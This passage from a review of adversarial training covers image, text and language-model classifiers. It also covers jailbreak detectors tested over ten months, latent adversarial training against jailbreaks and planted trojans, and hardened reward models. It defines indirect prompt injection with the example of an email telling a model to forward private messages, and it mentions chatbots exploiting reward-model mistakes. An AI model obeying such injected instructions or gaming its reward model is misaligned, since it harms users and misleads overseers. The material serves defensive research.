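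AdvProp also takes far more computation. With five attack steps, each update requires about seven passes through the network and back instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which proposes a faster version, reports that AdvProp reached only 66.8% accuracy with training shortened to 15 passes through the data, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training. A developer with a fixed amount of computation might therefore do better with ordinary training.

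### Small changes to word embeddings

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text attacks described earlier changed the words, but several training methods change the embeddings instead, usually producing numbers that don't correspond to any real sentence. This is called a feature-space attack, and developers who use it don't have to check whether a replacement word keeps the meaning.

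Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, start with a small random change to a sentence's embeddings and raise the loss in K gradient steps. Standard PGD training uses only the final change to update the model. FreeLB uses the changes along the way:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\Big]$$

X is the original embeddings, δₜ is the change after t steps and f is the model. Each attack step already computes most of what is needed to update the parameters, so averaging over the steps adds almost no computation to PGD. Averaging also trains the model on changes of several sizes.

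Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB, an adversarial training method, when fine-tuning language models (training a general model further on a particular task). It raised BERT-base's test score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The larger RoBERTa's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with seven models trained with FreeLB combined for each task.

On development data, which researchers use while building a model, RoBERTa's biggest gain was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences and has only 8,500 training examples. Its median score over five runs rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples and tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose only from 90.2% to 90.6%. On the hidden test data, however, the CoLA score rose only from 67.8 to 68.0. The test entry combined several models, so the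 comparison isn't exact, but development scores may overstate how much adversarial training helps.

*SMART* (2019) also changes embeddings during fine-tuning. It penalizes the model if its output changes much in response, and limits how far each update can move the model. It improved results on GLUE and several other benchmarks.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, brought this kind of penalty into pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of unlabeled text by guessing hidden words. Their method, ALUM, minimizes

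$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

The second term compares the model's output on the changed embeddings with its output on the originals, rather than with the correct label. This suits pre-training because several words may fit a gap equally well, and training shouldn't penalize the model for choosing one that differs from the label. The number α sets the strength of this penalty.

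ALUM takes longer than ordinary pre-training, so Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT for roughly the same time. SQuAD is a reading test scored by F1, which here measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Ordinary BERT, longer training | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
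| MNLI, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.8% |

Longer training alone accounts for almost half of ALUM's gain on SQuAD 1.1 and over a third of its gain on the other tests. The rest of the gain is good evidence for ALUM, since it remains when the two methods use about the same amount of compute.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why adversarial training helps accuracy with text when it often hurts with images. One is that pre-training uses unlabeled data, which also reduced the loss of accuracy in robust self-training. The other is that changes to embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do. They leave both ideas for later work. The size of the attack could also explain much of the difference. ALUM can change each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001, which is presumably far less than the difference between two words' embeddings. Weak attacks also worked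 better in the AdvProp experiments, at least on small networks.

### Lower accuracy on the original task and better transfer to new ones

A hardened network can also be a useful starting point for another task. In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and train it further on different data. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared hardened and ordinary starting networks on 12 classification tasks and on finding and outlining objects in images. The hardened networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet.

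Choosing a starting network by its ImageNet accuracy alone could therefore be a mistake. Hardening probably helps on new tasks because it discourages a network from using fine patterns that help on ImageNet but mean little elsewhere. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most influence a hardened network correspond better to what people notice in an image. The benefit on a new task requires labeled data from that task, so it doesn't help a deployed filter whose incoming data change before anyone has labeled the new examples.

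### A classifier with 1,689 examples

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, hardened a neural-network classifier that helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Bent crystals steer stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber, but only if each crystal is at a precise angle. As operators rotate a crystal, the classifier uses signals from two radiation monitors to classify whether the crystal is deflecting particles properly. Training data are often scarce in engineering, and in this case experts had labeled only 1,689 examples.

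The simulated attacker represents the worst plausible noise, some common to both monitors and some specific to each, since nobody is trying to fool this classifier. Fink and colleagues fine-tuned the existing network on PGD attacks of this kind. Accuracy under attack rose from 87.2% to 91.9% at the weakest noise strength they tested, from 79.4% to 86.2% at twice the weakest, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at four times the weakest.

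Clean accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.3% after adversarial training. On a test set of 296 examples, that is one more correct answer, which could easily be chance. The largest gain under attack was 55 more correct answers. Fink and colleagues suggest that the attacks worked as extra training data, but the clean result shows only that adversarial training did no measurable harm. The test used PGD, the same attack used in training, so it doesn't measure protection against a new attack.

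### Regularization, varied examples or better features

Adversarial training might raise accuracy on unmodified data by regularizing the model, by adding varied examples, or by leading the model to use features that work on more kinds of data. These explanations overlap, but a few experiments help separate them.

If regularization were the main cause, gains should be largest for models that can easily memorize their training data. Consistent with this, gains were larger on bigger EfficientNets, and they shrank for spam filters as the training sample grew. A result on RoBERTa, which had already been pre-trained on 160 gigabytes of text, fits less well. Further ordinary pre-training barely changed its MNLI accuracy, while ALUM raised it by 0.7 points. A shortage of pre-training text is unlikely to explain that gain.

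Training on randomly changed examples can raise accuracy on unmodified data without any search for the most damaging change. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on unmodified images rose from 94.6% to 95.1% with random rotations and shifts, and to 95.0% when training used the most damaging of ten random ones. The search helped only under attack, where accuracy was 67.7% after training on random changes and 73.9% after training on the most damaging ones.

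Training on small adversarial changes to pixels seems to add a benefit that ordinary data augmentation doesn't. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, which applies a fixed set of operations such as rotation and shearing. B7's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.5% with AutoAugment, 84.9% with AdvProp and 85.2% with both. AdvProp worked about equally well with three kinds of gradient attack, including one with no limit on the total change, so the exact threat model mattered little. A fairer control would use random noise of the same size, with its own normalization layers. The gain could be credited to the search for harmful changes only if AdvProp still did better than that control.

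The transfer experiments are the best evidence that adversarial training teaches a network better features. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on new ImageNet photographs but often more accurate on other tasks. If the training had acted only as regularization, keeping the networks from memorizing ImageNet photographs, it should have raised their accuracy on new ImageNet photographs too. AdvProp's larger gains on corrupted and restyled images also suggest better features.

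### Larger models and more data

AdvProp's gain grew with the size of the network. Xie and colleagues built a still larger EfficientNet, B8, and AdvProp raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5%. B8 then beat a network with over nine times as many parameters that had trained on 3.5 billion additional Instagram images. Attacked images can apparently substitute for some extra data, but this doesn't show whether AdvProp would still help a network that had already trained on the Instagram images. An earlier comparison of 55 image models found that pre-training on more data also improves accuracy on natural shifts, so the benefits of AdvProp and extra data may overlap.

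The gains on text were somewhat smaller for stronger models. Across eight GLUE tasks, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's average score by about 0.9 points and that of ALBERT, which started higher, by about 0.6. ALUM raised RoBERTa's scores on six of the eight tasks, mostly by less than half a point. It left one score almost unchanged and lowered the other slightly.

These experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and B8 has only 88 million parameters, so gains of less than a point may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026. Hou and Liu's small networks still showed the usual loss of clean accuracy in 2026, even after training on very weak attacks, but that accuracy was already so high that it had little room to improve.

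### Better accuracy without more resistance

A gain in clean accuracy is not evidence that a classifier will resist a new attacker. In Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison, ordinary self-training had the highest clean accuracy (96.4%) and the lowest accuracy under attack (0.3%). *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones. According to its fitted curve, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the L∞ change an attacker needs.

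The same applies when the gain comes from training on attacks. After training AdvProp, Xie and colleagues discard the layers that processed attacked images and keep the main layers, which never handled such images during training. They report accuracy on corrupted and unusual images but not under attack, so their results don't support using AdvProp as a defense.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much the worst small change to the embeddings could raise a model's loss. On two of their three datasets, either stability or accuracy improved while the other got worse, although they present the two as improving together. On CoLA, standard PGD training raised the score from 69.9 to 70.8 but made the typical worst-case rise in loss 21 times as large. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, FreeLB cut the worst-case rise by about two thirds, but accuracy fell from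 91.7% to 91.2%.

ALUM has slightly better evidence of protection against attacks it wasn't trained on. It correctly classified 50.1% of ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier language models, compared with 47.8% for an ordinary BERT with similar training time. But the pairs were written before ALUM existed, so their writers couldn't look for its particular weaknesses.

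## Text classifiers trained against human attackers

Changing one word in a sentence can change its correct label. Programs that attack text can't reliably detect when this happens, but people usually can, so several research groups have paid people to act as attackers.

A writer types an example into a web page, sees the current model's answer at once, and may earn a bonus if the model gets it wrong. Other people check the label. The developers then retrain the model on everything collected so far, and the writers attack the new version. After t rounds, the model's parameters are

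$$\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_0\cup A_1\cup\dots\cup A_t} L(\theta,x,y)$$

D₀ is the original training data, and Aₜ contains the examples people wrote to attack the previous round's model. Unlike the min-max objective, this formula has no inner maximum and no set S of allowed changes. Writers can produce any text, so every attack is something a person could really send. But nobody searches for the worst case, and a writer paid per success has reason to stop at the first example that works and to reuse the same trick. Each attack also takes a person's time and costs money, whereas a gradient method can generate a new attack on every training example at every step.

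### One round of attacks on question-answering models

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful comparison of adversarial and ordinary writing. The models in this study read a short passage and pick out the words that answer a question about it. The experimenters recruited 984 people, 741 of whom wrote questions. They randomly assigned the writers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool another language model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model to attack. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Writers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question that succeeded.

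The experimenters built three training sets of about 11,300 questions from the attacks on BERT. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, for example, the first set included those three, the second included three of the five chosen at random, and the third included three ordinary questions on the same passage. They then trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on each set. The table averages their published scores, which are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one. The three adversarial test sets come from an earlier project in which people wrote questions to fool BERT, RoBERTa and an older model, BiDAF. The twelve other test sets cover subjects from biomedicine to news.

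| Model and test | Ordinary questions | Adversarial writers, random choice | Adversarial writers, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, three adversarial sets | 17.7 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| RoBERTa, three adversarial sets | 24.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| ELECTRA, three adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| BERT, twelve other sets | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa, twelve other sets | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
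| ELECTRA, twelve other sets | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.5 |

Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's score on other adversarial questions by about 9 points, even though the people who wrote the training questions had attacked BERT, not RoBERTa. On the twelve other test sets, every model did best when trained on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that adversarial questions offer no clear benefit when the data change for reasons other than an attack.

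Most of the harm came from keeping only the successful attacks. Training on successes alone lowered the models' scores by 6 to 10 points on the twelve other sets, while training on a random sample of the same writers' questions lowered them by 1 to 3. This matters because hardening usually keeps only the successes, as McFadden and colleagues did with their Android malware.

Questions that fool a model are a skewed sample. Among the held-out questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them. In samples of 100 questions, arithmetic and other numerical reasoning came up 7 times among ordinary questions and 11 to 18 times among adversarial ones. RoBERTa clearly gained from adversarial questions on only one test, DROP, which people had also written to fool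 a model. Faulty questions may add to the harm, since a model also counts as fooled when the answer key is wrong, and the experimenters had only about a fifth of the questions checked.

A developer would normally add such questions to existing data, and the random choice then lowers the average on the twelve other sets only slightly. When RoBERTa also trained on 23,100 existing questions, the random choice of adversarial questions gave averages of 37.0 on the adversarial sets and 47.0 on the twelve others, compared with 28.7 and 47.7 for ordinary questions. This looks like a good trade for anyone who expects attackers, and the paper gives it less attention than it deserves. The set of successes still averaged only 42.2 on the twelve other sets, even with the existing data added.

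### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The question-answering study had only one round, and the models under attack never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds. The task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a passage. To make that many rounds affordable, they used only ten passages from old books and collected 550 sentences per round. One group of writers had no model to attack, one attacked the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one attacked a RoBERTa model that the experimenters retrained after every round.

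Three of the experimenters and five other researchers wrote the 979 test sentences about the same ten passages, without interacting with a model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences did best. By round twenty, the model trained on attacks against the updated model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which was therefore right about 79% of the time. The model trained on attacks against the fixed model scored between these two, and all the differences between the models were statistically significant.

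Wallace and colleagues say the result occurred because adversarial sentences are more varied, more complex and less predictable. The table shows some of their measurements on equal numbers of sentences, and the accuracy of a newer model, ALBERT, after training on each full collection.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
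| Different pairs of neighboring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other sentence (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Words per sentence | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels a model can guess without seeing the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

There is little evidence that variety explains the improvement. Sentences written against the updated model were 20% longer than ordinary ones but contained only 10% more distinct word pairs, and longer sentences would contain more anyway. Sentences written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones, yet training on them still produced a better model. The explanation in the last row fits the results better. If a model can often guess the label from the sentence alone, it can do well in training without using the passage, and both kinds of adversarial writing made this shortcut less useful.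 Variety may still explain why attacks on the updated model helped more than attacks on the fixed one.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Retraining the model between rounds can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on the fixed model also beat ordinary writing in the end. The total amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, because Wallace and colleagues had about 6,900 usable sentences from the attacks on the updated model, fewer than the 11,300 questions Kaushik and colleagues had. But Wallace and colleagues had almost 700 sentences for each passage, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions. When a passage has so many examples, ordinary writers have probably covered the obvious points, and a bonus for fooling the model pushes people toward less obvious ones.

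The choice of test matters more, because the expert test used the training passages and so measured how well a model had learned those ten texts. Wallace and colleagues' three models did about as well as the model they had started from on two public test sets with other texts. So neither study found a general gain on new material that nobody had written to fool a model.

The public test sets were not very sensitive, though. The starting model had already trained on three large collections, including the source of one of the two tests, so 7,000 more sentences about ten passages had little chance of improving it. That earlier training may also explain why adversarial sentences did no harm in this experiment.

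Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because accuracy from training on ordinary sentences soon stopped rising. However, results from their first four rounds suggest that ordinary sentences are better value on a small budget.

### Four rounds against a hate-speech detector

Hate speech detection is closer to spam filtering, since people who post hate speech do try to get past filters. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained twenty people to attack a RoBERTa detector over four rounds and collected about 41,000 entries, 54% of them hateful. They had trained the first detector on eleven public datasets with a total of 469,000 entries.

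The instructions changed from round to round. In the first, the writers used their own ideas. In the second, they worked from a list of 22 kinds of difficult text, such as misspelled slurs, hateful remarks phrased as praise, and harmless posts that quote hate to reject it. From then on, half of the entries were copies of others, changed just enough to reverse the label. In the last two rounds, writers also took ideas from real hateful posts online.

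The writers' success rate fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Part of the first drop may come from the altered copies, which people wrote without seeing the detector's answers. The writers were also getting better at their job, which would have raised the rate. Comparing the detectors on test entries from every round is fairer. Scores are the average of the F1 for hateful entries and the F1 for harmless ones, and bold marks rounds that the detector had not trained on.

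| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | **44.8** | **54.4** | **66.1** | **60.9** |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | **66.1** | **62.9** | **60.9** |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | **77.0** | **74.8** |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | **76.0** |

After training on one round of human attacks, the detector seemed to have doubled its score. It improved on attacks from round 2 but not on those from rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2 data then raised its scores on both later rounds by about 14 points, while adding round 3 data raised its round 4 score by only about one more point.

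The content of the examples people wrote apparently mattered more than the number of rounds. A detector trained only on round 2, without the public datasets, scored 74.9 on round 4, while one trained only on round 4 scored 69.6. The list of difficult cases and the altered copies both first appeared in round 2, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Rounds 3 and 4 also contained altered copies in the same proportion, which makes those rounds easier to prepare for than new kinds of attack.

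The writers' habits also caused problems. In round 2, some of them kept reusing the same sentence with different groups and insults, and Vidgen and colleagues had to ban such templates. The detector also performed substantially worse on entries by people whose writing it had never seen, so the team took about half of each later test set from such people. Other studies with few writers would do well to take the same precaution.

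The only test on data from outside the project used HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short examples that check for 29 particular strengths and weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first detector to 95% for the last, while the best of four existing detectors reached 77%. However, Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that the list of difficult cases in round 2 covers many of the same weaknesses, and two of them had helped to write HateCheck. They report no results on ordinary social network posts, so the gain for a company that moderates such posts is unknown.

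### The time a person needs to find a failure

The share of attacks that succeed is not very informative once a classifier is hard to fool, because people keep trying until something works. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured how long attackers took to succeed. They wanted a classifier that almost never misses a dangerous output, and used fan fiction as a harmless stand-in for danger. A language model continues a story by one sentence, and the classifier has to block any sentence in which somebody gets hurt.

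The classifier's adversarial training had three steps. Contractors first wrote stories that fooled it. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased these stories. Finally, contractors rewrote stories containing injuries, using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each lowered the classifier's score. The tool used gradients to choose which words to highlight, so these attacks were partly human and partly algorithmic. Every version of the classifier was trained on 166,210 examples, with attacks replacing some of the ordinary ones.

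| Average time to find a failure | Before hardening | After all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractors with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Hardening roughly doubled the time in both cases. Training on the earlier attacks had already slowed down people who used the tool, so the benefit carried over between kinds of attack. On ordinary stories, the classifier blocked 25.5% of harmless sentences before hardening and 24.5% afterwards, so the gain didn't come from blocking more text. Hardening also hadn't simply replaced old weaknesses with new ones, since stories that fooled the final version usually fooled the earlier versions too. In contrast, hardening the two-feature spam filter created a weakness that the ordinary filter didn't have.

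Performance on ordinary stories stayed about the same. Both the original and the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences, and one intermediate version missed 3. With so few misses, even a fairly large change in the failure rate could go unnoticed.

The low miss rate also depends on a strict threshold, which blocks about a quarter of harmless sentences. That hardly matters here because the language model can write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories as much as the unfiltered ones. Few other classifiers could use a threshold this strict; a spam filter, for example, would be useless if it blocked a quarter of legitimate mail.

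Twenty-six minutes is very little protection against a determined attacker. The times may also be too favorable, because the contractors tended to submit borderline cases. The worst of ten stories that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. Members of the research team, using the same tool with other strategies, found failures with plainly described injuries. Ziegler and colleagues take this as a sign that training needs a wider range of stronger attackers. Even the original classifier had some protection, because all versions trained with slight changes to their inputs, much like the embedding methods in the previous section. People still needed only 20 minutes to fool it without any tool.

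### Attacks written by language models

Writers are slow and expensive, and the GPT-3 paraphrases partly test whether a language model could replace them. People took longer to fool the classifier when 12,514 paraphrases were added to its training data than when it was trained on the contractors' stories alone, so some of the benefit carried over to human attacks. But GPT-3 only reworded stories that people had written, without adding new ideas.

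Many of the paraphrases weren't attacks, because they no longer described an injury. Ziegler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless, and human labelers marked just 21% of these as injurious, compared with 46% of the stories that contractors had written by hand. A developer who skipped the human labeling and assumed that every paraphrase kept the injury would have trained the classifier on thousands of wrong labels.

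Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model as an independent attacker. Since no program could determine with certainty whether a story contained an injury, they rewarded the model for stories on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless story, which was not the kind of failure the researchers were looking for. The model also kept producing similar stories. They did not pursue the idea far enough to collect rigorous data.

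The classifier's developers think this failure reflects a general obstacle. If a language model could judge injuries better than the classifier, they should use that knowledge to build a better classifier instead. That argument is weaker when the better judge is too slow or expensive to run on every input, because it can still label the training attacks. Their classifier had only 304 million parameters, and the language models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, so the failure in 2022 is weak evidence about what a current model could do. Experimenters could test this by training one classifier on model-written attacks and another on the same number of human-written ones, then measuring how long new contractors take to fool each one. The result would matter most for safeguards on deployed language models, where people keep inventing new attacks.

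## Language-model safeguards tested on attacks that appeared later

Companies that run language models rely on two kinds of safeguards. One is a separate classifier that checks what a user sends, or what the model is about to reply, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. The other is training the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore instructions planted in the material it reads.

A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page or document, which the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user may ask for a summary of new emails, and one of those emails may contain an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger.

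### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested jailbreak detectors on prompts from a later period than their training data. Their dataset contains 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data to label each prompt before a chatbot answers it, then tested it on the following nine months.

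Only the harmless prompts were recorded from ordinary chatbot use. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation based on a website where people voted on jailbreaks. The researchers used archived copies of the site to estimate the daily popularity of 76 jailbreaks, then drew ten a day, favoring those with many votes or fast-growing support. Most of the rest come from online forums. Nearly all were templates with a gap for a request, and the researchers filled each one with a different harmful request.

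The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at two false-positive rates.

| Detector | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the detector without updates missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month. Weekly retraining cut the average share missed from about 4% to 0.3%. It needed no human labels after the first month because the detector labeled each week's new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it as if those labels were correct. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly.

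Self-labeling was much less reliable when people labeled only the first week of data. A detector that then retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for one given human labels throughout. A detector that retrained on its own labels only every two months did no better than one that was never updated.

Retraining on only the least certain half of the prompts to save computation also failed. At a 1% false-positive rate, it lowered detection to 97.8%, slightly below the rate for the detector without updates. Uncertain examples helped when updating Android malware detectors because people supplied the correct labels, but a detector that labels its own examples is most likely to mislabel the ones it is uncertain about.

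The figures probably make retraining look easier than it is. With 76 templates and 3,000 draws, each template appears about 40 times on average, so many of the next week's attacks are old templates with a new request. The false-positive rate of 0.1% is also a rough estimate, because it corresponds to fewer than 20 harmless prompts.

This experiment measures drift and retraining but not hardening, because Piet and colleagues trained no detector on simulated attacks. The retrained detector missed only 0.3% of these jailbreaks, so even a perfect simulation of future ones would hardly have improved it.

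The retrained detector had far more room to improve on new kinds of attack. The researchers generated 2,800 prompts with two automated methods that were absent from the collection, and the detector caught only 9% of the prompts from one method and 12% from the other. Training on simulated attacks might help here if the simulation resembled the new method.

Piet and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks what a suspicious prompt does. When a prompt has produced a harmful reply, the monitor replaces the prompt's request with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a test model answers those too. It caught 40% and 59% of the prompts from the two automated methods. However, on the original collection it caught only 81.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, partly because it doesn't test failed attempts. It also acts only after the model has written a harmful reply, so it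 is better suited to alerting analysts to new attacks than to blocking them.

All of these tests assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. If an attacker adapted to the detector, self-labeling could weaken it. Any attack that got through would enter the training data labeled "harmless", and the next detector would learn to accept similar ones.

### Attacking a model's internal activations

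Whatever a new attack looks like, it has to work by changing the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, therefore simulated attacks on the activations, so that they didn't have to guess what a harmful input would look like. If f is the part of the model before the chosen layer and g is the part after it, training minimizes

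$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training uses the usual min-max objective but applies the change δ inside the model instead of to the input. If f only looks up each word's embedding, this becomes the embedding method that Zhu and colleagues used. Deeper layers represent an input more abstractly, and Casper and colleagues expected failures to be easier to trigger there than by searching possible inputs.

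The search can also reach activations that no real input produces, so this is another unrealistic attack. To limit the problem, the experimenters kept each activation within the range found in unattacked examples from the same batch.

They compared latent training with training on attacks against the input (pixels for images, embeddings for text). They also trained on random changes of the same size as the latent attacks, a control that the AdvProp experiments lacked.

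Latent training did best on images. The test used 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, none of which appeared in training. The experimenters measured the accuracy of many saved versions of each network on clean and on attacked images. Every version that no other beat on both measures came from latent training. Training on pixel attacks left most versions more vulnerable to the 18 attacks than before, though some improved. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training helped on their benchmark.

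The advantage of latent training was much smaller on text than on images. Casper and colleagues used Ziegler and colleagues' task of detecting injuries in stories, and tested the detector on attacks that people had written for that project. They used no human-written attacks in training. On a combined measure of clean and attacked performance, the improvement from latent training was 1.1% greater than the improvement from embedding attacks, compared with 68% greater for images. Latent training gave the best results where the detector balanced clean and attacked performance, but it didn't beat random changes or embedding attacks everywhere.

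Results for text generation were mixed. The experimenters first taught a chatbot, Llama-2-7b-chat, to produce some undesirable text and planted eight trojans, hidden triggers that each set off a particular nonsense reply. They then trained it on desirable text with each method. On one of two datasets, latent training removed undesirable text with less harm to desirable text than embedding attacks did. On the other, no method was clearly better. Latent training was better at removing trojans on one dataset, and embedding attacks were better on the other. Each of the three methods, including random changes, strengthened the trojans at some settings.

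The comparison gives latent training an advantage that a real developer would not have. Casper and colleagues tried several layers to attack and chose one based on clean and robust performance. They also report the best combinations of clean and attacked accuracy among many saved versions. A developer who doesn't yet know the attack can't use its success rate to make either choice. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that latent training is sensitive to the choice of layer and takes more effort to configure.

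*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri and Guo, 2024) followed up on the work of Casper and colleagues by testing jailbreaks, which the earlier study had not done. Its simulated attacker pushes the model's activations toward a specific unwanted behavior, while the original attacker only tries to make the model's answer worse. The new version of latent training resisted jailbreaks better than R2D2, an earlier defense, and needed far less computation. But developers now have to specify the unwanted behavior, so they must do some of the guessing that latent training was meant to avoid.

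*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) argues that latent training covers too few harmful behaviors to protect against the variety found in real jailbreaks. Its method starts from plain harmful requests and searches for varied harmful responses without a fixed target. The paper reports that this makes models much more resistant to jailbreaks without making them refuse too many borderline requests.

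### Changed words and inserted sentences

It can be hard to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, which makes attack success rates hard to compare. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided this problem by studying models that score texts. These include retrievers, which search a large collection for passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which order the results; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. An attack on such a model has a clear aim, such as making an irrelevant passage outrank a relevant one.

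They trained the models on several kinds of attack. For most of them, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the altered text x′ scored higher than the original x:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the alteration doesn't raise the score, so the model can lower the score of a damaged text without penalty.

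One test inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer. The attack counted as successful if this raised the score. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Simple character and word edits | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% |
| Word swaps guided by gradients | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
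| Small changes to embeddings | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
| Inserted content | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on changed words gave rerankers no protection against inserted sentences and gave retrievers very little. Training on inserted content worked well, but the test insertions were different sentences of the same kind as those in training. The low figures in the last two rows therefore don't measure protection against other ways of inserting text.

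In the opposite direction, training on inserted content protected some models against guided word swaps but not others. Rerankers became slightly easier to fool, with attacks succeeding after an average of 52 edits instead of 62. The reward model became harder to fool, with the average rising from 94 edits to 142. The number of edits is a better measure here than the success rate, because attackers could make up to 512 edits and most attacks eventually succeeded even against hardened models.

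Combining the four kinds of training gave broad protection with little or no loss of ordinary performance. The reranker's average score on standard search tests rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. However, the combined training included every broad type of attack used in the test, so the results are good evidence that one model can resist several known attacks, but weaker evidence that it can resist a type nobody has thought of.

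Another experiment came closer to testing an unforeseen attacker. Developers train chatbots to write answers that a reward model scores highly, and a chatbot may find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Nobody designs these attacks, and they change as the chatbot learns. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and others with hardened ones, then used a separate language model to compare their answers. With medium-strength hardening, it rated answers from the chatbot trained with the hardened reward model higher 46.3% of the time and those from the chatbot trained with the ordinary one higher 42.6% of the time, with the rest tied. A stronger limit on how far the chatbots could move from their starting point widened the gap to 46.1% against 39.9%.

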